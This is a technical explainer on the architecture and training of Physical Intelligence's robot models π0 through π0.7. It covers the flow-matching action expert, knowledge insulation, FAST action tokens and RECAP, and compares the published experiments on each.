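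Black and colleagues expected the action expert to need extra training on very noisy inputs, based on a comparison with image generators. When the input is nearly all noise, a network can do little more than predict the average answer. This is fairly easy for an image generator, because a caption like "a kitchen" fits a huge range of pictures and their average is a blur. A robot's camera images narrow down the next motion much more, so even the average motion depends on details such as where the handle is. Black and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not report comparing their distribution of noise levels with others. Ai and colleagues do not state which distribution they used for π0.7.

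π0's training omits timesteps above 0.999 because the finished model doesn't use them. With five equal steps, the expert runs only at timesteps 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

### Adaptive RMSNorm

The expert needs $\tau$ as an input because the correct velocity for the same mixture can vary greatly with $\tau$. In the carton example, the velocity for a mixture value of 0.4 is −0.345 at $\tau=0.2$. At $\tau=0.8$ it is +3, because the side is almost certain by then.

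π0 supplied $\tau$ once, at the entrance. A small network combined each noisy command with a code for $\tau$ made of sine waves, and the result became the action token. π0.7 uses adaptive RMSNorm instead, which lets $\tau$ influence the processing in every layer.

RMSNorm is a standard part of transformers that keeps the numbers in a token from growing or shrinking too much between layers. It divides a token's list of numbers $h$ by their root mean square, the square root of the average of their squares, and multiplies each by a learned factor. In the ordinary version, these factors stay fixed after training. In the adaptive version, a small network calculates them from $\tau$:

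$$\text{AdaRMSNorm}(h,\tau)=\gamma(\tau)\odot\frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}+\beta(\tau)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The scale $\gamma$ can strengthen some features at high noise and others at low noise, while the shift $\beta$ raises or lowers them. Black and colleagues (2025) describe a third quantity for π0.6, a gate that controls how much each part of a layer adds to the token. Tensor Auto's version of π0.7 also has a gate. For π0.7 itself, Ai and colleagues name only adaptive RMSNorm, so its exact form is inferred from π0.6.

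This arrangement also lets each of the 50 tokens have its own $\tau$. Commands the robot is already committed to can enter as finished, with $\tau=1$, while later ones are still noise. π0.7 uses this to join each chunk smoothly to the next.

### Computing the backbone only once

Information flows one way, from the backbone to the action tokens. The noisy commands and $\tau$ change at every step, but they can't affect the backbone's results, so the program runs the backbone once per chunk and stores the keys and values from its layers. In each of the five steps, only the expert runs, using the stored keys and values.

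Without the stored results, the backbone would have to make five passes, one for each expert step. By a rough count, all five expert steps together need about 4% as many multiplications as one backbone pass. Each expert step sends 50 tokens through 860 million parameters. The backbone sends 1,792 image tokens through the roughly 3.2 billion parameters of its main transformer, assuming four camera images, three subgoal images and 256 tokens per image, the number in Tensor Auto's version.

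The time saved is smaller than this count suggests, because the steps must run one after another. In π0, the ten expert steps took nearly as long as the backbone's single pass. This is one reason to keep the expert small and use few steps.

### Five steps instead of ten

π0 took ten steps of 0.1, and π0.7 takes five in all the experiments that Ai and colleagues report. The change came before π0.7, since Black, Ren and colleagues already ran π0.6 with five. None of these papers compares the motion quality at five and ten steps.

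In the carton example, halving the number of steps raises the share of undecided samples from 0.03% to 3.6%. The share is probably lower in real tasks. At 3.6%, a robot that computes two or three chunks per second would produce a bad one every ten to fifteen seconds, which is unlikely given π0.7's results on tasks like making espresso. Even choices are probably rare, because the images, past frames, subtask instruction and labels usually settle most of the motion before the first step. Once the arm has started around the left of the carton, its position also makes the left side the obvious continuation for the next chunk.

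### Flow matching and action tokens

RT-2 predicted actions as tokens, which also solves the averaging problem. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. It can give "left" and "right" nearly 50% each and "straight ahead" almost nothing, then sample one token from those probabilities.

The strongest argument for tokens concerns training. The model learns to predict them with the same loss it used for text, which Ai and colleagues describe as comparatively stable. Tokens also give an exact probability for a whole motion, whereas flow matching only optimizes an approximate bound.

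The arguments for flow matching are speed and precision. A language model generates tokens one after another, and each requires a pass through the large backbone. With one token per number, a chunk of 700 numbers would take 700 passes. Compression considerably reduces the number of passes, but they still have to happen in sequence. The action expert produces all 700 numbers together, in five passes through a much smaller network. Its outputs are also continuous, whereas representing movements as tokens means rounding each one to one of a limited set of values. This rounding matters little when the robot pushes a door shut but could matter when it fits a lid.

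π0.7 uses both. Its backbone learns from FAST tokens, while the action expert learns by flow matching and controls the robot.

### Does the robot really need several modes?

The usual argument for flow matching relies on examples like the milk carton. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether such choices explain flow matching's success. They trained flow-matching policies and ordinary least-squares policies with the same network designs on 28 common benchmarks, including fine-tuning π0 on 130 simulated tasks. The two methods performed about equally on most benchmarks. Flow matching was clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting a part.

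They then looked for modes directly, in situations where they expected to find them. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. From the same starting point, the flow-matching policy always sent the robot around the same side. In another test, they replaced each sampled motion with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply lower success if the samples lie on both sides of an obstacle. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on hanging a tool.

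Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage on precise tasks to two other features of flow matching, the noise added during training and the correction of the motion over several steps. They built a simple policy with only these features. It takes two steps, uses no randomness when it runs, and does not try to learn the whole distribution. It matched flow matching in almost all their tests. They think the combination works because it keeps motions plausible when the robot gets into a situation unlike its training data.

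One of their results is more consistent with the traditional explanation than they acknowledge. To remove any choice between modes, they recorded new training data from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow matching still succeeded more often than least squares, at 72% versus 64%. But on the original human demonstrations the rates had been 78% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Variation in the human data, whether distinct modes or smaller inconsistencies like pauses, may account for more than half of flow matching's original advantage.

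How far the study applies to π0.7 is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks cover a single task with fairly uniform demonstrations. π0.7 learns from many robots, from operators with different strategies and from failed attempts, so its data must contain far more situations with several different continuations. But its detailed prompts are meant to separate those continuations, and the better they do so, the less ambiguity is left for flow matching to resolve. Training a least-squares version of π0.7 would show how much flow matching contributes, but Ai and colleagues did not train one.

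### What the backbone and the expert do in π0.5

The design suggests that the backbone determines what the robot should do and the expert determines how it should move. Grant, Zhao and Wang looked for this division of labor inside π0.5 and four other VLAs, mostly in simulation, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026).

The researchers' main method was to transplant activations. They recorded the activity inside π0.5's action expert while the robot successfully performed one task, such as putting soup in a basket. Then they gave the robot a different task in a different scene and overwrote the expert's activity with the recording at every moment. Across 1,968 such episodes, the motion resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time, excluding moments that were too close to call. The robot completed the requested task in only 2.6% of episodes. Random activity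 of the same strength had no such effect.

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. In 50 more trials, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded place, and the arm went to the old position every time. They conclude that the expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a motion tied to fixed positions in the workspace and not to the object.

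That conclusion is stronger than the transplant can support. The transplant overwrote layers 16 and 17 at all 50 action positions. π0.5's expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last two, and little remains after them except the conversion into commands. By that point the expert has to encode a specific motion, whatever information it used to compute that motion. Replaying these layers will therefore send the arm to the old position even if the earlier layers track the object correctly. The control trials suggest that they do, because without the transplant the arm went to the object's new position.

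Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of episodes on a set of tasks where the same scene allows several goals. When Grant and colleagues inserted backbone activations recorded with the correct instruction, success rose to 80%. The action expert can evidently carry out a task without the text instruction if the backbone's activations specify the goal.

They also trained simple classifiers to identify the current goal from the activations. The classifiers were right 76.4% of the time using the backbone's activations and 62.6% using the expert's. The difference is modest, and the expert also carries a good deal of information about the goal. The matching claim, that the expert encodes the physical state of the scene better than the backbone, is based on measurements from SmolVLA, a much smaller model that connects its backbone and expert differently.

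Some of this must hold for π0.7 because of how it is built. Its expert also has no direct access to the instruction, so the goal has to come through the backbone, and the expert's last layers must also encode a specific motion. The finer division of labor may differ because π0.7 has a newer backbone, a larger expert, a memory of past frames, and subgoal images, which can convey positions as well as goals.

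The tie to fixed positions is the finding least safe to assume for π0.7. Grant and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks, where objects tend to stay in similar places and a network can do well by memorizing positions. π0.7 learned from many homes and robots, and Ai and colleagues ran it without fine-tuning. A fairer test of π0.5 and π0.7 would be to transplant activations at an early layer of the expert, move the object, and check whether the later layers correct the motion. Outside researchers can run this test on π0.5, but only Physical Intelligence has the weights for π0.7.

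## How the backbone and the action expert are trained together

When robot training begins, the backbone has already learned from web text and images, while the action expert starts with random parameters. If the gradient passes from the expert back into the backbone, as it did in π0, it can damage what the backbone has learned. π0.7 blocks this gradient with a recipe called knowledge insulation. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues developed the recipe at Physical Intelligence and described it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

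### How a random expert can spoil a good feature

Suppose the backbone outputs a single number $h$, the expert multiplies it by its own parameter $w$, and the correct command is 1. The backbone's value, $h=1$, is already ideal, but $w$ happens to start at −0.5. With the squared error $L=(wh-1)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=2h(wh-1)=-3,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=2w(wh-1)=1.5$$

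A training step of size 0.1 moves $w$ from −0.5 to −0.2, which is the right direction. It also moves $h$ from 1 to 0.85, although nothing was wrong with $h$. If the backbone also used $h$ to recognize the word "spoon", the step makes it slightly worse at that.

Driess and colleagues show a robot controlled by π0 ignoring a command to put a spoon in a bin and grasping a piece of trash instead. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) had already found in *FAST* that π0 often ignored instructions after training on DROID, a public collection of robot recordings.

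The recordings may contribute to the problem. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a recording has many images but usually only one instruction. A new expert can often predict the next motion from the images alone, so its gradient does little to preserve the backbone's ability to understand language.

### Two losses and a one-way boundary

Knowledge insulation trains both parts at the same time:

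1. The backbone receives the images, the joint positions and the prompt, followed by the recorded action chunk in the form of FAST tokens.
2. It learns to predict each FAST token from the input and the FAST tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. On other examples, such as questions about web images, it predicts ordinary text with the same loss.
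3. The action expert learns the same chunk by flow matching, using the backbone's keys and values.
4. The flow-matching gradient changes the expert's parameters and stops where the expert reads from the backbone.

In the attention formula for an action token, the stop looks like this:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\,[\text{sg}(K_B);K_A]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[\text{sg}(V_B);V_A]$$

The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ leaves a number unchanged when the network computes its output, but treats it as a constant when the program computes the gradient. *FineART* (2026), which uses the recipe for a two-armed robot, shows with the chain rule that the flow loss has a gradient of zero for every backbone parameter. In the example above, $w$ would still improve and $h$ would stay at 1. Because the two losses train separate parameters, Driess and colleagues could add them without tuning their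 relative weight.

The FAST tokens and the expert's action tokens cannot attend to each other, so the model cannot copy the answer for one group from the other.

Stopping the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone would make little sense without the FAST tokens, which train the backbone to predict robot actions. Web training does little to make the backbone represent how far the gripper is from a handle, and with the gradients stopped, the expert's training can't do so either. Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the backbone completely, and report 0% performance. Freezing does less harm once a backbone has been trained on robot data. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), training only the expert during the final fine-tuning still gave 93.05% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, compared with about 97% when the backbone was trained too.

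### How FAST compresses a motion

The older way to turn actions into tokens divides the range of each joint into 256 bins and records one bin number per joint and time step, which produces 700 tokens for one second of two-armed motion. Neighboring values are nearly identical, so a model can get a low loss by copying the last one. Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this by having a small transformer draw a smooth curve through four points. As they increased the number of samples from 25 to 800, the error rose steeply, until the model just repeated the first value.

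FAST compresses the motion first, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. Take one joint that moves at a steady speed from −0.5 to 0.5 over 50 steps, in units where most of the training data lies between −1 and 1. The discrete cosine transform expresses its positions $a_t$ as a sum of waves:

$$C_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{50}}\sum_{t=0}^{49}a_t\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(t+\frac12)}{50}\right),\qquad k\ge 1$$

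$C_0$ is proportional to the average position, which is 0 here. The later coefficients measure faster and faster waves.

| Stage | Result for this joint |
|---|---|
| Original positions | 50 numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| First eight coefficients | 0, −2.07, 0, −0.23, 0, −0.08, 0, −0.04 |
| All coefficients, multiplied by 10 and rounded | 0, −21, 0, −2, 0, −1, then 44 zeros |

Only three nonzero numbers remain. Converting them back gives the original motion with a typical error of about 0.01, or 1% of the distance the joint travels. For a whole robot, FAST combines the lists from all joints, with the slowest waves first, so the model predicts the overall shape of the motion before the details. Byte-pair encoding, which also compresses text for language models, then replaces common runs of numbers, including the long runs of zeros, with single tokens.

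On recordings of shirt folding, FAST reduced the 700 tokens to an average of 53. One second of motion took roughly 30 tokens per arm across robots with different control rates. The rounding error doesn't directly affect π0.7's motions, because its action expert learns from the original commands.

Pertsch and colleagues also used FAST tokens to control robots directly, with a model called π0-FAST. It matched π0 with a fifth of the computing time for training, but took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of motion, while π0 took 100. Knowledge insulation is an attempt to combine π0-FAST's quick training with π0's quick responses.

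### The 2025 experiments

Driess and colleagues built their model on π0's architecture and retrained the competing designs on their own data. They ran each policy for ten episodes per task. In table bussing, a robot arm followed commands to sort 12 objects into two containers. In another task, an arm had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put three items inside and close it. They also tested shirt folding and four household tasks with mobile robots.

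Driess and colleagues' recipe scored highest on the real robots. π0 had trouble following instructions in both the table bussing and drawer tasks. π0-FAST followed them well, but took twice as long to clear the table and often failed to open the drawer. When they trained on data from many robots, π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as their recipe to reach a similar level at table bussing. Using both kinds of action output adds about 20% to the cost of training, so reaching that level still costs roughly six times as much with π0.

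Stopping the gradient probably contributed little to that speed. π0 also lacked the FAST tokens and the web data, and π0-FAST learned as quickly as the new recipe. The fair test is a comparison with what Driess and colleagues call joint training, which is identical except that the expert's gradient reaches the backbone. The jointly trained model had problems with language in the drawer task. At table bussing, it did well after training on one type of robot but completed less of the task after training on many.

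The differences are smaller on the public benchmarks. On a set of real tabletop tasks from the DROID benchmark, the recipe scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45 (each ±0.09), so the order could be due to chance. The recipe set a record of 96.0% on LIBERO-90, the largest group of LIBERO tasks. It scored 85.8% on the long tasks, below the 94.5% of a competing model, OpenVLA-OFT.

### Does the gradient erase web knowledge?

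Robot training seems to make a backbone lose some of its general knowledge. X Square Robot, a robotics company, trained a 4-billion-parameter VLA without the gradient stop. According to the company's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model scored 15.0 points lower than the original VLM on questions about everyday images and 21.8 points higher on locating objects from a robot's viewpoint.

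The team then compared four training strategies. All four scored similarly on image questions, with the gradient stop only marginally ahead. In pilot runs, learning to predict action tokens could lower these scores substantially when the data had too few questions about robot scenes. Knowledge insulation does not prevent this drop, because training on FAST tokens still changes the backbone even when the action expert's gradients are blocked.

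*Wiring Matters* (2026) has the clearest evidence that a gradient from an added part can do harm. It tests an extra output that learns affordances, the ways a robot can act on an object. The model succeeded on 96.2% of simulated tasks when this output's gradient was stopped, but only 85.5% when it wasn't, which was 7.6 points worse than with no extra output. Without the stop, the model still found unique objects perfectly, but it did worse on tasks where the robot had to use the instruction to choose. However, the affordance output is a side task, while an action expert's gradient carries information about the robot's actual job.

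Xu and colleagues blame the expert's random start more than the gradient as such. They first trained an expert on images and motions without any language, then connected it to the instructions. In simulated pick-and-place tests, the average success rates were:

| Starting point of the expert | Gradient reaches the VLM | Gradient blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 57% |
| Trained on images and motions | 83% | 80.5% |

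Preparing the action expert mattered far more than blocking its gradient. However, the versions with the gradient blocked apparently had no action tokens to train the VLM, so they were closer to a frozen backbone than to π0.7's recipe. Xu and colleagues' method also helped least on an architecture like π0's.

The X Square team tried blocking the expert's gradient from the backbone early in training and letting it through later. On five real-robot tasks, the robots achieved 49.6% of the possible task progress, compared with 57.0% when the gradient flowed from the beginning. The early block should have helped if the expert's random start were the whole problem. After the early stage of training, the expert's gradient accounted for only about 5% of the change in the backbone.

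### Does blocking it restore attention to language?

In the 2025 experiments, a second remedy was to add web data. When Driess and colleagues trained on image captions and questions alongside robot data, jointly trained models could also follow language well without the stop-gradient. Removing the web data hurt joint training the most. They found the web data particularly important for handling objects the robot had never seen.

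In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an additional benefit from the gradient stop in self-driving models that also learned from questions about images. The models had to write a short reason for each driving decision. When training included action tokens, 64.7% of the reasons passed an automatic check with the gradient stop and 64.9% without it. This test covers only one narrow use of language, but a loss of web knowledge might well have shown up there.

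Insulated models can still ignore new instructions. Xu and colleagues tested π0.5, which they classify as insulated, on a version of LIBERO in which the instruction names a different object in the same scene. π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in each group of tasks. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that language following remains far from perfect, and suspect that the model learns to predict the task from the scene.

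### Can FAST tokens teach the backbone enough?

Stopping the expert's gradient also deprives the backbone of useful information about which details precise motion requires. Hancock and colleagues therefore varied the action tokens and the stop independently. They used simulated driving and three simulated kitchen tasks, and ran the kitchen tasks with both a rebuilt π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The table combines their results with those from X Square's real robots and MolmoAct2's own fine-tuning tests. Figures are percentages of progress, except for LIBERO, where they are success rates.

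| Test | Tokens, stop | Tokens, no stop | No tokens, stop | No tokens, no stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Square, five real tasks | 31.9 | 57.0 | not tested | 36.6 |
| Driving | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Rebuilt π0.5, kitchen tasks | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| MolmoAct2, kitchen tasks | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| MolmoAct2, LIBERO fine-tuning | 97.05 | 97.20 | not tested | 96.95 |

The third column confirms that blocking the gradient without providing action tokens works poorly. But even with tokens, blocking the gradient never improved the score, and in three of the five tests it lowered the score by more than ten points. In both sets of kitchen tests, the best version used neither action tokens nor a gradient block. The X Square team also found that the expert learned more slowly with the gradient blocked and ended with a higher flow loss, so the discrete tokens apparently lacked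 some information the expert needed.

These results contradict those of Driess and colleagues, and several differences could explain why. X Square used its own learned tokenizer, a different optimizer and a relatively short training run. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, and their rebuilt π0.5 learned mainly from a 350-hour dataset. They also cite a score of 40.0% for a published π0.5 model trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, which they classify as insulated too. That model beat all four of their own versions, so the stop does not prevent good performance when there is enough data.

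The effect of stopping the expert's gradient from reaching the backbone also depends on training order. When Hancock and colleagues trained the driving backbone with action tokens for 100,000 steps before adding the expert, the stop made almost no difference. Progress was 64.8% with it and 64.6% without it. A backbone that has already learned a lot about actions may have less to gain from the expert's gradient.

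Other developers have kept the gradient stop. *DM0* (2026) and *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, both use variants of the recipe. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes letting the gradient through but limiting how it can change the backbone.

Ai and colleagues state in a single sentence that π0.7 uses knowledge insulation. They test the model without the quality labels, the recordings from earlier robot tests or the most varied data, but they don't test it without the gradient stop. π0.7 has the FAST tokens, web data and large robot dataset that seem to make the stop safe to use. However, the same web data may also make it unnecessary, and the 2026 results raise the possibility that π0.7 would control its robots better without it.

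## What changed from π0 and π0.5 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence first paired Gemma 3 4B with an 860-million-parameter action expert in π0.6, five months before π0.7. The table below covers the company's main models since October 2024. π\*0.6 is π0.6 with further training on its own attempts at a task, so the two share a column. The π0 and π0.5 papers do not state an image size, so the image size listed for π0.5 comes from OpenTau, Tensor Auto's open-source collection of rebuilt robot models.

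| | π0 (October 2024) | π0.5 (April 2025) | π0.6 and π\*0.6 (November 2025) | π0.7 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | PaliGemma, 3 billion | PaliGemma, 3 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
| Action expert | 300 million | 300 million | 860 million | 860 million |
| Expert's share of parameters | 9% | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Image size in pixels | not in the paper | 224 × 224 | 448 × 448 | 448 × 448 |
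| Denoising steps | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint positions | one token, to the expert | text, to the backbone | text, to the backbone | one token per moment, to the backbone |
| Training | flow matching through the whole model, then fine-tuning | FAST tokens, then FAST tokens with flow matching | knowledge insulation; π\*0.6 adds RECAP | knowledge insulation, with recordings of mixed quality |
| Prompt | instruction | task, subtask, control mode | task, subtask, optional metadata; π\*0.6 adds an advantage label | task, subtask, metadata, control mode, subgoal images |
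| Memory of past images | none | none | none, except in the MEM variant | up to six frames per camera |

The expert grew from 0.3 billion of the model's 3.3 billion parameters to 0.86 billion of 4.86 billion, roughly doubling its share. Much of this growth comes from the change of backbone, because the expert needs one layer for each backbone layer, and the number of backbone layers rose from 18 to 34.

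The individual layers may not have become wider. In π0, each expert layer represents a token with 1,024 numbers and expands it to 4,096 in the step that processes tokens separately. If π0.6 kept these sizes but had 34 layers, Gemma 3's arrangement of attention heads, and an adaptive RMSNorm that calculates a scale, a shift and a gate twice per layer, its expert would have about 861 million parameters, almost exactly the published number. This suggests that π0.7's expert is a deeper version of π0's, though this is an inference. By the same count, π0.5's expert would have about 430 million parameters, so the published 300 million probably leaves out its adaptive RMSNorm.

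### π0: a general model to fine-tune

Black and colleagues chose Google's PaliGemma for π0 mainly because it was convenient and small enough for real-time control. They trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. They count tasks broadly, so clearing a table is one task even though it involves many kinds of dishes and trash. Public datasets made up 9.1% of the training mixture.

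The company had far more recordings of difficult tasks, such as folding laundry, than of others. To keep these tasks from dominating, Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of examples. A combination with 100 times as many examples as another gets only about seven times the weight. They also gave every robot's commands the same format, a list of 18 numbers, which is enough for two arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a lifting torso. For simpler robots, they filled the unused places with zeros.

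After pre-training, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0 for particular tasks, using about 5 hours of recordings for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest. Pre-training used varied data to expose the model to mistakes and recoveries, which are rare in clean demonstrations. Fine-tuning then used consistent data to teach it one fluent way of doing the task.

Black and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on seven long tasks, including folding laundry from a bin, building a cardboard box and packing eggs into a carton. π0 averaged more than half of the available points on every task over ten trials. Pre-training helped most on the hardest tasks. In a separate test, a robot had to put a plastic container in a microwave. With one hour of recordings for fine-tuning, π0 did much better than the competing methods, but with five hours it did about as well as they did. For a task that simple,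 pre-training mainly reduced the amount of new data required.

In practice, π0 was a starting point for specialist models. Black and colleagues acknowledged that it still didn't perform some tasks reliably and that they could not predict how much data a new task would need.

### π0.5: naming the next step before acting

With π0.5, the company turned to homes that the robot had never been in. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had one network do two jobs. It first writes the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the motion for it:

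$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the overall task, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask and $a$ the action chunk. The first factor does not contain $\ell$, so the motion depends on the task only through the subtask. If someone asks for the dishes to go in the sink and the model writes only "put down the plate", it generates the motion without the destination. π0.6 and π0.7 use both the task and the subtask to generate the motion, which avoids this problem.

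The most relevant training data was about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The other 97.6% came from:

- robot arms fixed in place in many other homes
- various robots in laboratories, including public datasets
- labels for subtasks and for the objects they involve
- captions, questions and object locations for web images

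In the first stage of 280,000 steps, the model learned only to predict tokens, including FAST tokens that represented the robot's actions. The researchers then added a randomly initialized action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps with both token prediction and flow matching. For this second stage, they dropped the laboratory recordings and kept only successful home recordings below a certain length. They also added examples in which a person guided the robot through a job by choosing each subtask in turn.

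There are two versions of π0.5. The original paper describes no gradient stop between the expert and the backbone, and Physical Intelligence's release list dates knowledge insulation to 28 May 2025, five weeks after π0.5. According to papernotes' *π₀.₆ Model Card*, a set of Chinese reading notes, the company later released an improved version, trained with insulation, in its public code. This explains why some later studies classify π0.5 as an insulated model.

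### How π0.5 did in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and succeeded consistently in each home. Most of these jobs took two to five minutes. Physical Intelligence also showed π0.5 cleaning whole kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes.

In more informative tests, run in mock homes, the researchers varied the number of locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved with more locations, and at 104 it was about as good as that of a control model trained on data from the test homes. But performance fell sharply when they trained only on mobile-robot data, even if that data came from the test homes. Recordings from other robots evidently taught π0.5 skills that the 400 hours of mobile-robot data did not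 cover well enough.

Removing web data made no significant difference to the household tasks overall, but it made the model significantly worse at picking out kinds of objects missing from the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. It also made the model worse at choosing subtasks.

π0.7 can run with or without subtask instructions, so a comparison of π0.5 with and without them is relevant. π0.5 did best when it wrote its own subtasks, outperforming even a version in which a human expert chose them. The second-best version was trained on subtask labels but wrote no subtasks when it ran. A version trained without the labels did significantly worse, which suggests that much of the benefit came from training on them. The version that used GPT-4 to choose subtasks did worst.

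π0.5 still made mistakes that memory might have prevented. It sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. When the arm hid a spill from the camera, the model had no earlier image to go by. Black and colleagues suggested adding memory and more detailed prompts, both of which are in π0.7.

### π0.6: a larger backbone and optional metadata

The company published the π0.6 model card, a short technical description, on 17 November 2025. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) confirms that π0.6 uses Gemma 3 4B, an action expert with 860 million parameters, and knowledge insulation. π0.6 was also trained on more data from several kinds of robots than π0.5 was.

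The card compares π0.6 with the insulated version of π0.5, with neither model fine-tuned for the test tasks. These approximate results are what papernotes reads off its charts:

| Task | π0.5 | π0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold shirts and shorts from a basket | 0% success | 65% success |
| Build a cardboard box | 0% success | 20% success |
| Clear a table | 80% success | 100% success |
| Fold a shirt laid out flat | 85% success, 20 per hour | 85% success, 50 per hour |
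| Make a bed | 1.2 of 5 points | 3.5 of 5 points |

π0.6 also did better with unfamiliar instructions. Success rose from about 28% to 48% on mobile robots and from 37% to 63% on stationary ones. The card has no experiments that change one thing at a time, so the gains could come from the backbone, the larger expert, the new data or the prompts. Tasks like folding laundry were also in the training data. The results show that π0.6 needed less fine-tuning than π0.5, but not that it could learn an entirely new skill from a prompt.

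There is some evidence from outside the laboratory, though it comes from the company and its partners. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6 ran a laundry robot without human help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence also quotes a partner that packs online orders, which noticed a significant improvement with each generation from π0 to π0.6 but gave no figures.

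π0.6's prompt could include metadata as well as a description of the task. Amin and colleagues divide the model's language input into the task and "metadata that further modulates how the task is performed", and the notes on the model card list metadata as an optional input. Ai and colleagues therefore simplify when they write in the π0.7 paper that π0, π0.5 and π0.6 all used a short description of the task. They also leave out the label for control mode, which was already in π0.5's prompt and marks whether the commands are for the joints or the gripper's pose.

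Neither account of π0.6 gives an example of its metadata, so it is unclear whether π0.6 already had labels for speed, quality and mistakes. π0.7 clearly adds a documented set of these labels and a large body of flawed recordings to apply them to.

### RECAP: telling the model which actions were good

A model that copies its demonstrators perfectly is only as fast and reliable as they are. To overcome this limit, Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model using a score for the results of its actions. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) compares the method to the way a person learns to assemble boxes, first from instruction, then from a coach's corrections, and finally from practice.

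One round of RECAP works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network, the value function, learns to estimate from the images how many steps remain until success. It expects a very bad score if the attempt is heading for failure.
3. The value function rates each stretch of motion by comparing the situation before and after it. This rating is the advantage.
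4. The robot model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its prompt.
5. When the robot runs, the prompt contains "Advantage: positive".

The score is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. The value $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. With a window of 50 steps, the advantage is

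$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function estimates that a robot making espresso has 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it estimates 320. The advantage is $-50-320+400=30$, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot instead fumbles the coffee holder and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is $-50-420+400=-70$. In practice, the values are rescaled to lie between −1 and 0 so that long and short tasks are comparable.

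An advantage counts as positive if it exceeds a threshold for that task. For pre-training, the paper's main text puts the threshold at the 30th percentile, but the appendix says about 30% of examples should be positive. These conflict if the main text means the 30th percentile of advantages, which would make about 70% positive. The appendix is probably right, since it also gives positive shares of about 40% for most later rounds and 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts. Human corrections always get the positive label.

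Bayes' rule shows why a text label can improve the robot's behavior:

$$P(a\mid \text{positive})=P(a)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

Suppose the robot picks up the coffee holder quickly in 20% of recordings. If 75% of the quick pickups and 30% of all examples are labeled positive, quick pickups make up $0.2\times0.75/0.3=50\%$ of the positive examples. A model that has learned these proportions will move quickly half the time when prompted for a positive advantage. Its next attempts will include more quick pickups, and another round can raise the share again.

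This approach suits flow matching because it keeps the ordinary training loss. Many reinforcement-learning methods need the exact probability of a motion, which flow matching does not readily provide. Amin and colleagues tried one of these methods, PPO, on the same laundry recordings, as well as a method that gives good examples more weight. Both performed far worse than RECAP, and the weighting method produced a much slower robot.

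### What the π\*0.6 specialists achieved

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate π\*0.6 model for each type of task. Compared with versions trained only on demonstrations of the same task, the final models more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

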